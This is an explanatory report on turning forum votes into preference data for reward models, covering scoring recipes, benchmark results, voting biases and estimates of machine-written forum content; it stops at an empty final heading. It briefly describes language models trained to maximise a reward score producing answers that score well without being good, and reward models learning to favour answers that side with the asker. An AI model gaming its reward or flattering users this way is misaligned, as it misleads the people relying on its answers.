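# Public forums as a source of human preference data when AI writes and votes

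## How do forum votes become preference data?

Preference data is a record of which answers people like better. Companies that build language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to train them to give answers that people find helpful. Much of it comes from paid workers who compare answers one pair at a time. Some comes from public forums, where people have voted on each other's answers for years without any thought of AI. The main forums are Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, a network of more than 170 question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is the programming site Stack Overflow.

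Stack Overflow co-founder Joel Spolsky explained how voting was meant to work in *Stack Overflow Launches*, the 2008 Joel on Software post that opened the site to the public. Readers vote right answers up and wrong or inferior ones down, so that the best answers rise to the top of the page. The person who asked can also mark one answer as "accepted", which puts it above all the others. Spolsky wanted to spare the next programmer a long and muddled discussion. Each vote is also a judgement of how one text compares with the others on the page, and millions of these judgements have accumulated.

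### Why developers want pairs

Developers collect comparisons between answers because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually recognise one. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes the core intuition behind the method as the idea that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt (the question or instruction), with a label showing which one people preferred. The label is only relative, so a model can still learn from the pair when both answers are right or both are wrong.

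*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a pair of Stack Exchange answers as an example of its training data. Someone asks how to make minted, a package that colours program code in documents, recognise extra C++ keywords. One answer, with 14 upvotes, names the source file and roughly where to edit it, then lists problems this may cause later. The other, with 4 upvotes, suggests in a single sentence that the asker write a new parser for the language. The answer with more upvotes becomes "chosen" and the other "rejected".

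Forum votes are attractive mostly because they cost less than commissioned judgements. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, point out that a language model can easily produce two candidate answers to any prompt, while getting people to judge them is slow and expensive. Lambert estimates that collecting these judgements well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and counts a contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one. On a forum, both the answers and the judgements already exist. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used forum datasets of millions of pairs, compared with thousands to tens of thousands in a typical set of purpose-made comparisons.

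### From pairs to a score, and from a score to a chatbot

Preference pairs alone cannot train a chatbot on new questions, because nobody has voted on its answers to them. Developers therefore use the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model or preference model, which gives an answer a score that predicts human preference. They usually start with an ordinary language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number for a given prompt and answer.

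The link between scores and preferences is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Lambert notes in *Reward Modeling* that only differences matter, because adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. A score of 4 is therefore meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

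To fit the scores to the labels, developers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the model predicted the label badly. For one pair it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose:

$$L = -\ln P(\text{chosen preferred to rejected}) = \ln\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, it gives the chosen answer a probability of about 0.73 of being preferred, and the loss is about 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point below, the probability falls to 0.27 and the loss rises to 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss, and each pair pushes on the score difference with a strength equal to the probability the model gave the rejected answer, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that contradict what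 the model has already learned therefore have the strongest effect, and the formula does not distinguish useful corrections from bad labels.

The formula also leaves out the size of the majority, so a lead of 14 votes to 4 gets the same label as a lead of 5 to 4.

A trained reward model can steer a language model in more than one way. The simplest is best-of-N sampling, which works without changing the language model. The model writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, the language model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and the reward model scores them. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. To keep the language model close to its starting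 point, training also applies a penalty that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's next-word probabilities have drifted from their original values.

The penalty is there because the score is only a stand-in for what people want, and a language model trained hard enough to maximize it will produce answers that score well without being good. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick add in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) that developers have rarely released their reward models or tested them rigorously, so the step at which human values enter the system has also been the hardest to inspect. Any patterns in the votes, sensible or not, pass through the reward model into the chatbot.

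Developers seldom train a preference model on forum pairs alone. Askell and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, used them in a middle stage they called preference model pre-training. A language model learns first from ordinary text, then from millions of forum pairs, and finally from a small set of comparisons that people made for the purpose. The forum stage teaches the model, in general terms, which answers people favour, so it needs fewer of the expensive comparisons afterwards. *WorldPM*, from the Chinese company Alibaba and Fudan University, applied the same idea with more data and put the result into Alibaba's internal training process.

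### Three recipes for turning votes into pairs

A forum stores questions, each with a list of answers and their vote scores. To turn these into preference pairs, someone has to decide when a difference between two scores counts as a preference.

Askell and colleagues began with a public copy of Stack Exchange and gave each answer a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\left(\log_2(1 + \text{upvotes})\right) + 1 \text{ if the asker accepted the answer}$$

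An answer with negative votes scores −1. ("Upvotes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes, since a plain count can't be negative.) An accepted answer with 15 upvotes scores 4 + 1 = 5, and one with 3 upvotes and no acceptance scores 2. The logarithm compresses the scale, so answers with 2 to 4 upvotes all score 2, those with 5 to 10 score 3, and those with 11 to 21 score 4. The first few votes therefore affect the score much more than later ones, and small differences between the top answers on a popular page disappear. Acceptance adds as much as about doubling the upvotes, so an accepted answer with 15 upvotes and an unaccepted one with 31 both score 5.

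For each question, they then drew two answers with different scores, skipping questions that had no such pair. This gave 5.8 million training pairs. They turned each pair into two comparisons by putting the word "good" or "bad" in front of the answers. The model had to score the better answer higher when it was labeled "good" than when it was labeled "bad", and the worse answer higher when it was labeled "bad". In effect, the model learned to classify answers as good or bad instead of ranking one above another, and they found that this usually transferred better to other preference datasets.

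Their method for Reddit was simpler. They compared two sequences of comments that differed only in the last comment and counted the one whose last comment had more upvotes as better. They did not consider when the comments were posted.

Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) to correct that omission. They drew it from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice, and documented it in early 2023. They worried that an early comment might collect more votes simply because more people saw it. Most of a page's eventual readers see a comment posted an hour after the question, but only latecomers see one posted the next day.

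SHP counts a comment as preferred only if it was posted later than the other and still scored higher. Say one comment goes up at nine in the morning and ends with a score of 40, and another goes up at noon and ends with 60. The pair goes into the dataset because the noon comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the morning comment's lead could reflect quality or exposure, so the pair would stay out. Under this rule, the earliest comment on a page can appear in SHP only as the loser, however good it is. The rule also doesn't correct for the bias created by Reddit showing scores to readers, since a high score tends to attract more votes.

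SHP also requires that the question date from before 2023 and have a score of at least 10, and that each comment have a score of at least 2. It excludes comments from moderators, deleted accounts and the person who asked. About 385,000 pairs remain. In *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google trained a reward model on SHP and used its scores to tune a version of PaLM 2. A larger PaLM 2 model, used as the judge instead of a person, preferred the tuned model's answers to a baseline's 63% of the time. A successor dataset, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, covers Stack Exchange as well as Reddit.

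*WorldPM* uses the simplest rule and has the most pairs. Wang and colleagues subtract downvotes from upvotes, count acceptance as one more upvote, and pair any two answers whose totals differ. They don't take logarithms of the votes or account for time. Most Stack Exchange questions have only one answer and many answers have no votes, so much of the site is excluded. The rest yielded about 15 million pairs.

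The choice of scoring rule can determine which answer is labelled better. For example, an accepted answer might have 2 net votes and an unaccepted rival 4. Under the Anthropic rule, the accepted answer scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the rival 2, so the accepted answer is labelled better. Under the *WorldPM* rule, they score 3 and 4, so the rival is labelled better. SHP's rule, if applied to the same page, would ignore acceptance and favour the rival, but only if the rival was posted later. None of these rules is mistaken. They give different weight to the asker, one person who may have tried the solution, and the voters, several people who may only have read it.

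### What all three take for granted

The recipes disagree about arithmetic and timing, but they share two assumptions. People wrote the answers, and people cast the votes.

Both were reasonable in 2021, though even then the fit was not perfect. Askell and colleagues removed comments by bots from their Reddit data. They could not do the same for votes, because the recipe uses only vote totals, which don't show who voted. Stanford describes the text of SHP as "human-written" and presents this as its main difference from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which people compared answers written by a language model.

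*WorldPM* depends most on these assumptions. Wang and colleagues tried discarding pairs where an existing reward model disagreed with the voters, but decided against it. Such a filter keeps only the pairs that the old model ranks as the voters did, so the new model learns to reproduce the old model's rankings. They concluded that developers should treat apparent contradictions in the votes as "manifestations of genuine human preferences" and leave them in. This is a good argument as long as people produced the contradictions, but if software did, leaving them in preserves the software's choices.

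The assumption that people cast the votes matters more than the assumption that people wrote the answers. HH-RLHF shows that machine-written answers, meaning those for which a language model produced all or most of the text, can still yield human preference data if people judge them. A machine vote is one where software chose the direction, whether that software is a simple bot, an AI agent or somebody's AI assistant. When machine votes decide which of two answers ranks higher, the label on that pair no longer records what people prefer, whoever wrote the answers. Machine-written answers and machine votes are both contamination when they appear in data that developers treat as human. Since late 2022, language models have written a growing share of forum content.

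A detector is a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. Its false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly flags as machine-written, and its detection rate is the share of machine-written texts it correctly flags. Given 900 human answers and 100 machine-written ones, a detector with a false positive rate of 2% and a detection rate of 80% would flag 18 of the human answers and 80 of the machine-written ones, missing the other 20. The operator can usually make a detector stricter, but it then flags more human text as well as more machine-written text, so neither rate means much without the other.

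## How good was forum preference data to begin with?

The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who compared Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora before choosing one for their main training run. They took 800,000 preference pairs from each forum and trained a separate reward model on each set, starting from the same 7-billion-parameter language model. They then tested the three reward models on five benchmarks made up of answer pairs in which one answer is agreed to be better. A reward model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it rates that answer higher, so guessing would score about 50%.

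Two of the benchmarks come from a collection called PPE. One consists of choices by visitors to Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two chatbots, and the other pairs correct answers with incorrect ones. In RMB, GPT-4 picked the better answers and people checked its choices. RewardBench and RM-Bench cover ordinary chat, reasoning, code and safety, and include deliberately flawed answers. For comparison, the team included ArmoRM, an existing open reward model of similar size.

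| Training data | PPE, visitors' choices | PPE, correct answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Its mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| ArmoRM | 60.2 | 64.3 | 72.3 | 89.8 | 75.4 |

A reward model trained on Stack Exchange data beat those trained on the other forums on all five benchmarks, and beat ArmoRM on two. More surprisingly, a model trained only on questions from the network's mathematics site did about as well as one trained on the whole network, which suggests that voters there reward something broader than knowledge of mathematics.

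Wang and colleagues attribute Stack Exchange's advantage over Quora to stricter quality control, and a filtering experiment partly supports this. They tried, and later abandoned, a filter that dropped pairs where an existing reward model's ranking differed from the voters'. It raised Quora's RewardBench score from 69.0 to 85.4, but Stack Exchange's only from 84.4 to 84.9. Quora probably had many more labels that conflicted with a good reward model's rankings. But the filtering model itself scores 91.9 on RewardBench, and its rankings influenced which pairs remained, so 85.4 overstates what Quora's voters contributed.

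### What 15 million pairs taught

For the main run, the team gathered about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, as many as they could, and trained models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, using each pair once.

Reward models improved most steadily at spotting flawed answers, a skill that makes their scores harder to game. In three of the test sets, the worse answer reads well but contains a factual error, goes off topic or leaves something out. At every model size, the loss on these sets fell as a power law, so each doubling of the training data cut it by about the same proportion.

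On tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics, coding and science problems, improvement depended on the model's size. The smallest model didn't improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, and only the largest improved on all of them.

More data did not help with matters of taste. Wang and colleagues tested their models against the choices of Chatbot Arena visitors, trained annotators and GPT-4, and each time the loss soon levelled off or rose. They suspected that style was the cause, because some judges like long answers with headings and bullet points, and the models gave these features less weight the longer they trained. Correcting for length and formatting barely changed the results for the trained annotators' choices but changed the other two sets of results a lot, and the largest model then generally outperformed the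 middle one. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because extra training pairs still brought no improvement after the correction, which the team leaves as an open question.

Some test labels are also wrong. One Chatbot Arena visitor asked for a proof or disproof that if *a* divides *b* and *c* divides *d*, then *a* + *c* divides *b* + *d*. This is false (2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13), yet the visitor preferred the answer that "proved" it. The forum-trained model scored that answer −1.84 and the correct one 0.76. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those scores imply a 93% probability that people would prefer the correct answer. The researchers chose this example, so we can't tell from it how often such errors occur.

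Alibaba's internal tests come closest to showing how useful the votes were in practice. Wang and colleagues trained two 72-billion-parameter preference models on the company's own comparisons, but only one had first been trained on forum votes. They then used each model to tune a chatbot. The forum training added 7.9 points in coding, 5.0 in following instructions and about 4.5 in creative writing, which are the gains of "4% to 8%" reported in the paper. It added only 2.3 points in mathematics and 1.1 in open-ended questions. The tests use a method in which a language model judges the answers, so they don't directly measure what people thought of them.

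Forum votes taught reward models most about correctness, but developers can now check much of that without a reward model, by running the code or comparing the result with a known solution. Wang and colleagues make this point and conclude that reward models remain indispensable mainly in subjective areas, where better annotation would help more than additional forum pairs. However, the gain in creative writing was about twice the gain in mathematics, which suggests that forum votes can also help in subjective areas.

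It is also unclear how much of the data came from people. The paper appeared in 2025, more than two years after ChatGPT, and Wang and colleagues don't give a cutoff date or describe any screening for machine-written text. Stack Overflow opened in 2008, so most of the pairs probably predate chatbots, but the results may not reflect human data alone.

### How many paid comparisons the votes replaced

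In 2021, before AI writing and voting on forums became a problem, Askell and colleagues measured how much it helps to train on forum data first when few purpose-made comparisons are available. They trained models on pairs from Stack Exchange and Reddit and on Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. They then trained the models further on small datasets for seven tasks: judging summaries, choosing the most sensible continuation of a scene, and five kinds of ethical question.

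With 500 task-specific pairs, the public data clearly improved accuracy for models above roughly 1 billion parameters and did nothing for smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs it still helped the large models, but less.

Part of the benefit came from the "good" and "bad" labels that Askell and colleagues put in front of answers. Compared with training on the rankings directly, the labels added about 5 percentage points of accuracy at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. This is probably because a model trained on rankings learns the forum's detailed ranking and must unlearn much of it when the next task ranks things differently, while a model that learns a rougher sense of good and bad has less to unlearn. An experiment with artificial data appeared to confirm this.

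The researchers also tried replacing the worse Reddit comment in each pair with one written by a language model. This version transferred better to the summary and scene tasks, though both contain machine-written text, which may have given it an advantage. The researchers knew which text was machine-written and always labelled it as worse, which nobody does on a live forum.

Wang and colleagues found the same diminishing benefit at a larger scale. When they further trained their 72-billion-parameter model on about 7,000 purpose-made pairs, the forum stage raised its accuracy on one coding test from 60.8% to 69.3%. With about 800,000 pairs, the forum stage raised accuracy only from 72.2% to 73.5%. It did not consistently improve results on safety tests with any of the sets. Losing forum votes would therefore most hurt developers who can afford few comparisons of their own.

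### Forum votes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use this data. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) used four datasets for its reward models, and only SHP, Stanford's collection of Reddit comments, had human labels. Afzali and colleagues trained on SHP and scored the results with SteamSHP, a preference model that Stanford's language group also published. *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters* (2026) uses SHP to study training across several participants, each with its own small set of preference pairs.

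Creative writing is a newer use of forum preference data. Stories have no right answer to check against, so readers' votes are unusually valuable. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where people write fiction in response to a prompt. Its 43,827 training pairs come from stories posted before 2023, and its 2,480 test pairs come from later ones. Its best reward models agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested without special training. *EnGRICH* (2026) uses the same collection for both training and testing.

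Fein and colleagues tested whether Reddit users' taste in stories extends to other readers. They had language models write new stories for 40 prompts, ranked the stories with their reward model, and showed paid readers the top and bottom story for each prompt. Readers preferred the top story 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. The taste does extend to other readers, but the margin is small for a comparison between the highest- and lowest-ranked stories.

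Fein and colleagues used only test stories dating from after 2 January 2023, because they wanted stories that language models were less likely to have seen in training. The stories therefore also date from after ChatGPT's release. The paper calls them human-written but doesn't describe any check that they are.

A test from late 2026 gave much worse results for Reddit. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, tuned three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on several preference datasets. They trained each model to imitate the preferred answers, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without a separate reward model. Another language model judged the results. With HelpSteer3, a set of comparisons by annotators who followed written guidelines, the models improved as the data grew.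 With SHP, the Reddit dataset, they levelled off or declined, and all three fell below their performance before any tuning.

Banerjee and colleagues tried to improve SHP by keeping only four question-and-answer subreddits, requiring the winner to have more than twice the loser's score, and taking one pair per post, but this didn't close the gap. They suggest that Reddit scores reflect visibility, humour and community norms as well as helpfulness, that imitating comments gives a model the wrong tone for an assistant, and that SHP gives it no consistent target length. They did not test these explanations separately.

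The tone problem is in the comments, not the votes, so a reward model, which only scores answers, avoids it. This may be why Sidahmed and colleagues saw an improvement when they used SHP to train a reward model. The two experiments used different models and judges, though, so the comparison is loose.

In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) give another reason to treat writing and voting separately. They trained models on answers from SHP and Stack Exchange, either weighting all answers equally or giving more weight to popular ones. Favouring popular answers made the models better at predicting votes, which reflect what people like to read, but worse at predicting what people write. Favouring unpopular answers, or assigning the same weights at random, also made the models worse at predicting human writing.

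Forum data has also lost some of its price advantage. Banerjee and colleagues generated pairs with one language model and labelled them with another for 1 or 2 cents each, so the labels record a model's preferences rather than people's. At every budget they compared, these pairs did at least as well as the human datasets. But the researchers priced a human pair at $1.30, which overstates the cost of SHP, whose labels cost nothing to commission.

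### Faults that predate chatbots

Early answers collect votes from more readers, which affects a reward model indirectly. The model's input is only text, so it can't learn when someone posted an answer. But when a mediocre early comment gets more votes than a better late one, training raises the score of the early comment's traits. If quick answers share traits, such as brevity or an obvious joke, the model learns to score those traits higher, and otherwise the label is noise.

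Fein and colleagues correct for this with SHP's rule that the later post must have won, which the Anthropic and *WorldPM* recipes lack. To measure the effect, they trained a reward model of about 1 billion parameters on 395,000 pairs chosen without regard to time. It reached only 65% on their test, less than the same model trained on the corrected set, which had roughly a ninth as many pairs. The test pairs had passed through the same corrections, which favours the corrected training set, but the difference is still striking given how much smaller that set was.

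Length is harder to judge because it is only partly a fault. On Stack Exchange, longer answers tend to score somewhat higher, which Wang and colleagues regard as natural, since a longer answer often took more effort. But reward models exaggerate this tendency. Early in training, theirs picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 57% of the time when it was the shorter. With more data, the first figure held steady and the second rose. A small forum dataset is therefore likely to produce an undertrained reward model, which would push a chatbot towards padding.

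Wang and colleagues don't correct their data for length bias, relying on scale to reduce its effect. Fein and colleagues found that the longer story won in about 65% of their pairs, so they discarded pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. Without this step, a reward model trained on 1.03 million pairs plateaued at 70% accuracy and usually chose the longer story. However, some readers prefer longer stories for good reasons, and the balanced data no longer reflects that preference.

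People also upvote posts for reasons other than helpfulness. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs, they found that winning stories often had a twist, a punchline or clever wordplay, while grammatical mistakes did not generally distinguish the losing stories. Humour is part of what makes a story good, but it may not improve an answer about medicine or tax, and a reward model trained on Reddit votes can't distinguish those given for humour from those given for helpfulness.

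A similar problem is that people may vote for a comment because they agree with it. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) reproduces an SHP thread in which someone who halves the sugar in recipes asks why recipes contain so much. The top comment, with 101 votes, explains how sugar balances rich ingredients. The next two, with 15 and 14, mostly say that the commenter cuts the sugar too. The explanation won easily, but the 29 votes for the other two could mean "this helped" or "me too". None of these studies measures how often people vote out of agreement. If it is common, a reward model will learn to favour answers that side with the person asking.

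No recipe removes votes for humour or agreement, since a vote carries no reason with it. Restricting the data to serious subreddits ought to help, but that was one of the remedies that failed for Banerjee and colleagues. Cho and colleagues take a different approach and trust narrow wins less. Instead of treating the winner as certainly better, they estimate the probability that people prefer it from the votes for each comment, $v_A$ and $v_B$:

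$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{v_A + c}{v_A + v_B + 2c}$$

The constant $c$ sets how much evidence it takes to move the estimate away from 0.5. With $c = 1$, a lead of 101 to 9 gives 0.91, 14 to 9 gives 0.60, and 15 to 14 gives 0.52.

They tested this on SHP by comparing tuned models with their own starting points. Ordinary DPO made LLaMA 7B worse, winning only 42% of comparisons on Reddit questions. The softer labels raised this to 52%. On a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the difference was within the margin of error. The formula treats the votes as if readers had chosen between the two comments, although a Reddit reader can upvote both or see only one. It is also unclear whether reward models need this correction, since Wang and colleagues found that pairs decided by a vote or two trained theirs about as well as pairs with wider margins.

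The last fault is that forum voters are not representative of people in general. Fein and colleagues cite reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and accept that their reward models reflect the consensus of those groups. None of the recipes can correct for this, because reweighting existing votes cannot supply the opinions of people who never visit the forums.

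Wang and colleagues nevertheless describe what their model learns as "world preference", partly because training on programming, mathematics or other Stack Exchange sites gave similar results. That shows that the preferences carry over between subjects within a single network, but not that people outside the network share them. The flat results on matters of taste give some reason to doubt that they do.

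## How much of what is posted is now machine-written?

Recent estimates are that a few percent of what people read on Reddit is machine-written. On Quora, the share reached nearly 40% of answers in 2023. For Stack Exchange, whose votes produced the best reward models in *WorldPM*, the most useful count dates from June 2023 and covers only Stack Overflow. The raw numbers are hard to compare because they come from different methods, and most depend on detectors that make mistakes.

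### Quora and Reddit after ChatGPT

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, collected 245,131 answers from Quora, 982,440 comments from Reddit and about 1.2 million articles from the blogging site Medium. The Quora and Medium texts date from January 2022 to October 2024, and the Reddit comments from January 2022 to July 2024. The team compared 14 detectors and kept the best, which they had trained on human text and on the output of 12 language models. It classified 98% of their test texts correctly.

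The detector flagged about 2% of Quora answers at the start of the period, 15% in December 2022 (just after ChatGPT's release), and 39% in August 2023. By autumn 2024 the share had fallen to about 20%. Sun and colleagues suggest that Poe, a chatbot service that Quora launched in 2023, first encouraged people to post AI answers and then disappointed them, but they don't test this. The detector may also have missed text from newer models, though it did well on text from several models that were not in its training data.

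The share of Reddit content flagged as machine-written hardly changed. It was about 1.3% for most of 2022, reached 2.9% in February 2023 and then stayed between 1.9% and 3% until July 2024, when it was 2.45%.

### Correcting for a detector's errors

A flagged share combines the machine-written texts that the detector caught with the human texts that it wrongly flagged:

$$\text{flagged share} = \text{true share} \times \text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{true share}) \times \text{false positive rate}$$

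Solving for the true share gives the correction:

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}$$

Suppose a detector flags 4% of posts, with a false positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 80%. The true share is (4 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 3.8%. Out of 1,000 posts, 38 are machine-written. The detector misses 8 of them and flags the other 30, along with about 10 of the 962 human posts, for a total of 40 flagged posts. The misses and false flags nearly cancel out here, but they often don't.

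Sun and colleagues measured false positive rates of 1.36% on Quora and 1.70% on Reddit. If the detector caught about 98% of machine-written posts, in line with its overall accuracy, correcting for these errors leaves Quora's peak at 39% but lowers Reddit's July 2024 share from 2.45% to 0.8%. About two thirds of the Reddit comments flagged that month would then be human-written.

The 0.8% estimate for July 2024 is uncertain because it depends on the detector's false positive rate. Before ChatGPT, the detector flagged only 1.3% of Reddit comments, less than its measured false positive rate, so the formula gives a negative share for most of 2022. Using 1.3% as the false positive rate instead raises the July 2024 estimate to 1.2%. When little of the text is machine-written, a small error in the false positive rate can change the estimate by half.

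On Quora the detection rate matters more. Sun and colleagues made their test texts with a few fixed prompts, and people who post AI answers may write more varied prompts or edit the results. If the detector caught only 70% of real machine-written answers, the August 2023 share would be 55%.

The false positive rate also varies with the writer. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) ran an old OpenAI detector on 59,947 Reddit posts. The detector flagged 1.9% of posts by people who were probably autistic and 1.5% of posts by other users. Some of the flagged posts may have been machine-written. Still, the gap of 0.4 percentage points is half the corrected estimate for all of Reddit, so applying one false positive rate to every subreddit could make subreddits appear to differ when they don't.

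### Later measurements of Reddit

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) checked for machine-written text in 51 large subreddits from 2022 to 2024. They used Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that scores how closely a text follows the word choices a language model would make. To limit false positives, they tested only texts of at least 250 tokens (roughly 190 words) and counted a text as machine-written only if the detector gave it a probability of at least 0.99. The length minimum excluded about three quarters of the 38 million comments collected.

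The share of machine-written comments peaked at 6.33% in r/askscience and 7.69% in r/malefashionadvice, both in July 2023, and at 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023. In r/politics it never exceeded 1.28%. These peaks come from the subreddits with the highest shares of each type, so they are a poor guide to Reddit's average, which La Cava and colleagues describe as marginal.

The r/teenagers figure is the least convincing of the four. The detector flagged comments there even before ChatGPT, and many of them were repetitive and unpunctuated. La Cava and colleagues attribute these to earlier text generators. But a teenager who types the same phrase over and over also produces very predictable text, which the detector might flag too.

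They regard their estimates as very conservative, and lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 doubled them. The extra detections could be machine-written comments that the strict threshold missed, or human comments that the looser one wrongly flagged. The correction formula can't separate the two without error rates for each threshold on Reddit comments.

The most recent figures come from Pangram, a company that sells AI detectors. In April 2026 it launched a browser extension that checks posts as people scroll past them. According to PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows*, the company then analysed 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words from users who had agreed to share their results. The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop* gives the shares that Pangram classified as fully AI-written:

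| Site | 50 to 250 words | Over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

Reddit had the lowest overall share of the five sites, at 4.4%. Pangram says its detector wrongly flags one human text in 10,000. If that is right, only about 1 in 440 of the posts it flagged on Reddit was written by a person. Pangram benefits commercially from high estimates, but *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (Wu, Ng and colleagues, 2026) cites independent tests in which the detector made few false positives.

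The sample is a bigger problem than the detector. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, argues in 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* that the figures are a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector are more likely to block or mute accounts that post AI text. That is plausible, but these users may also visit different sites and subreddits from other readers, which could bias the figures in either direction.

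Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared average detector scores instead of classifying individual posts. They used Fast-DetectGPT to score 274,411 posts from 2021–22 and 2024–25, then tested whether the average had changed more in information-seeking communities, such as r/legaladvice and r/techsupport, than in hobby communities such as r/knitting. If the detector always scores some group of writers too high, the error cancels out because it is present in both periods.

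Four language models wrote posts under the titles of real ones so that scores could be converted into shares of posts. GPT-4o's posts scored 2.48 points higher than human posts on average. The average score in the information-seeking communities rose 0.053 points relative to the hobby communities, so the extra machine-written share is 0.053 / 2.48, or 2.1% of posts. The same calculation gives 3.4% with GLM-5.2, a 2026 model whose posts are harder to recognise.

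This is a difference between two groups of communities, so it leaves out any machine-written text that both groups gained equally. Average scores fell in both groups between the two periods, and the information-seeking communities looked more machine-like only because their scores fell less.

### Why the estimates differ

The studies disagree partly because they set different minimum lengths. On four of Pangram's five sites, long posts were more often machine-written than short ones, so a study that tests only long texts will tend to find a higher share. Sun and colleagues tested Reddit comments of 150 characters or more, about 25 words, while La Cava and colleagues required more than seven times that length. However, La Cava and colleagues also used a strict threshold, which tends to lower the share found. Nobody has measured the machine-written share of very short comments well, because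 detectors need more text.

Studies also differ in how they treat edited text. Sun and colleagues trained their detector to classify a human post as AI if a language model had polished it. Pangram has a separate category for mixed text. On X, it classified 23.9% of articles as fully AI-written and another 22.9% as mixed or AI-assisted, so the AI share is 24% or 47%, depending on whether it includes the second group.

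Wu and colleagues scored 995,629 LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 for how heavily AI had written or edited them, rather than sorting them into categories. Authors in the United States averaged 0.49, which could mean that most posts were partly edited or that about half were entirely AI-written. The distinction matters for preference data because an answer that a person worked out and a chatbot rephrased still contains that person's knowledge.

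Most studies also miss posts that moderators have already removed. Ibrahim and Zaki, for example, excluded both removed and deleted posts. Tech Brew reported in July 2026 that Reddit uses language models to catch about 25,000 spammy posts and comments a day. Not all of that spam is machine-written, but Reddit receives more machine-written text than surveys of the remaining posts can find. For a preference dataset, the remaining posts are usually the relevant ones, since removed answers seldom end up in it.

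Pangram measures what its users see, whereas La Cava and colleagues tried to measure everything posted in their chosen subreddits. A post that nobody reads can't appear in Pangram's sample, and a popular post is more likely to appear than an obscure one. Preference datasets have a similar bias because they need answers with votes. SHP, for example, leaves out comments with a score below 2. Pangram's sample may therefore be closer to what a preference dataset would contain, at least for recent posts.

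The machine-written share also depends on when the texts were published. For *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026), Pew Research Center ran almost half a million English-language web pages through one of Pangram's detectors. It found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release, but in only about a tenth of all the .com pages it sampled in 2026, presumably because many of those were older. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports a share of nearly 25% by August 2026 in a sample of more than 5 million pages. Forums also mix old and new texts, so a dataset covering all of Stack Overflow since 2008 would contain a much smaller machine-written share than one built from last month's answers.

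### What moderators were finding

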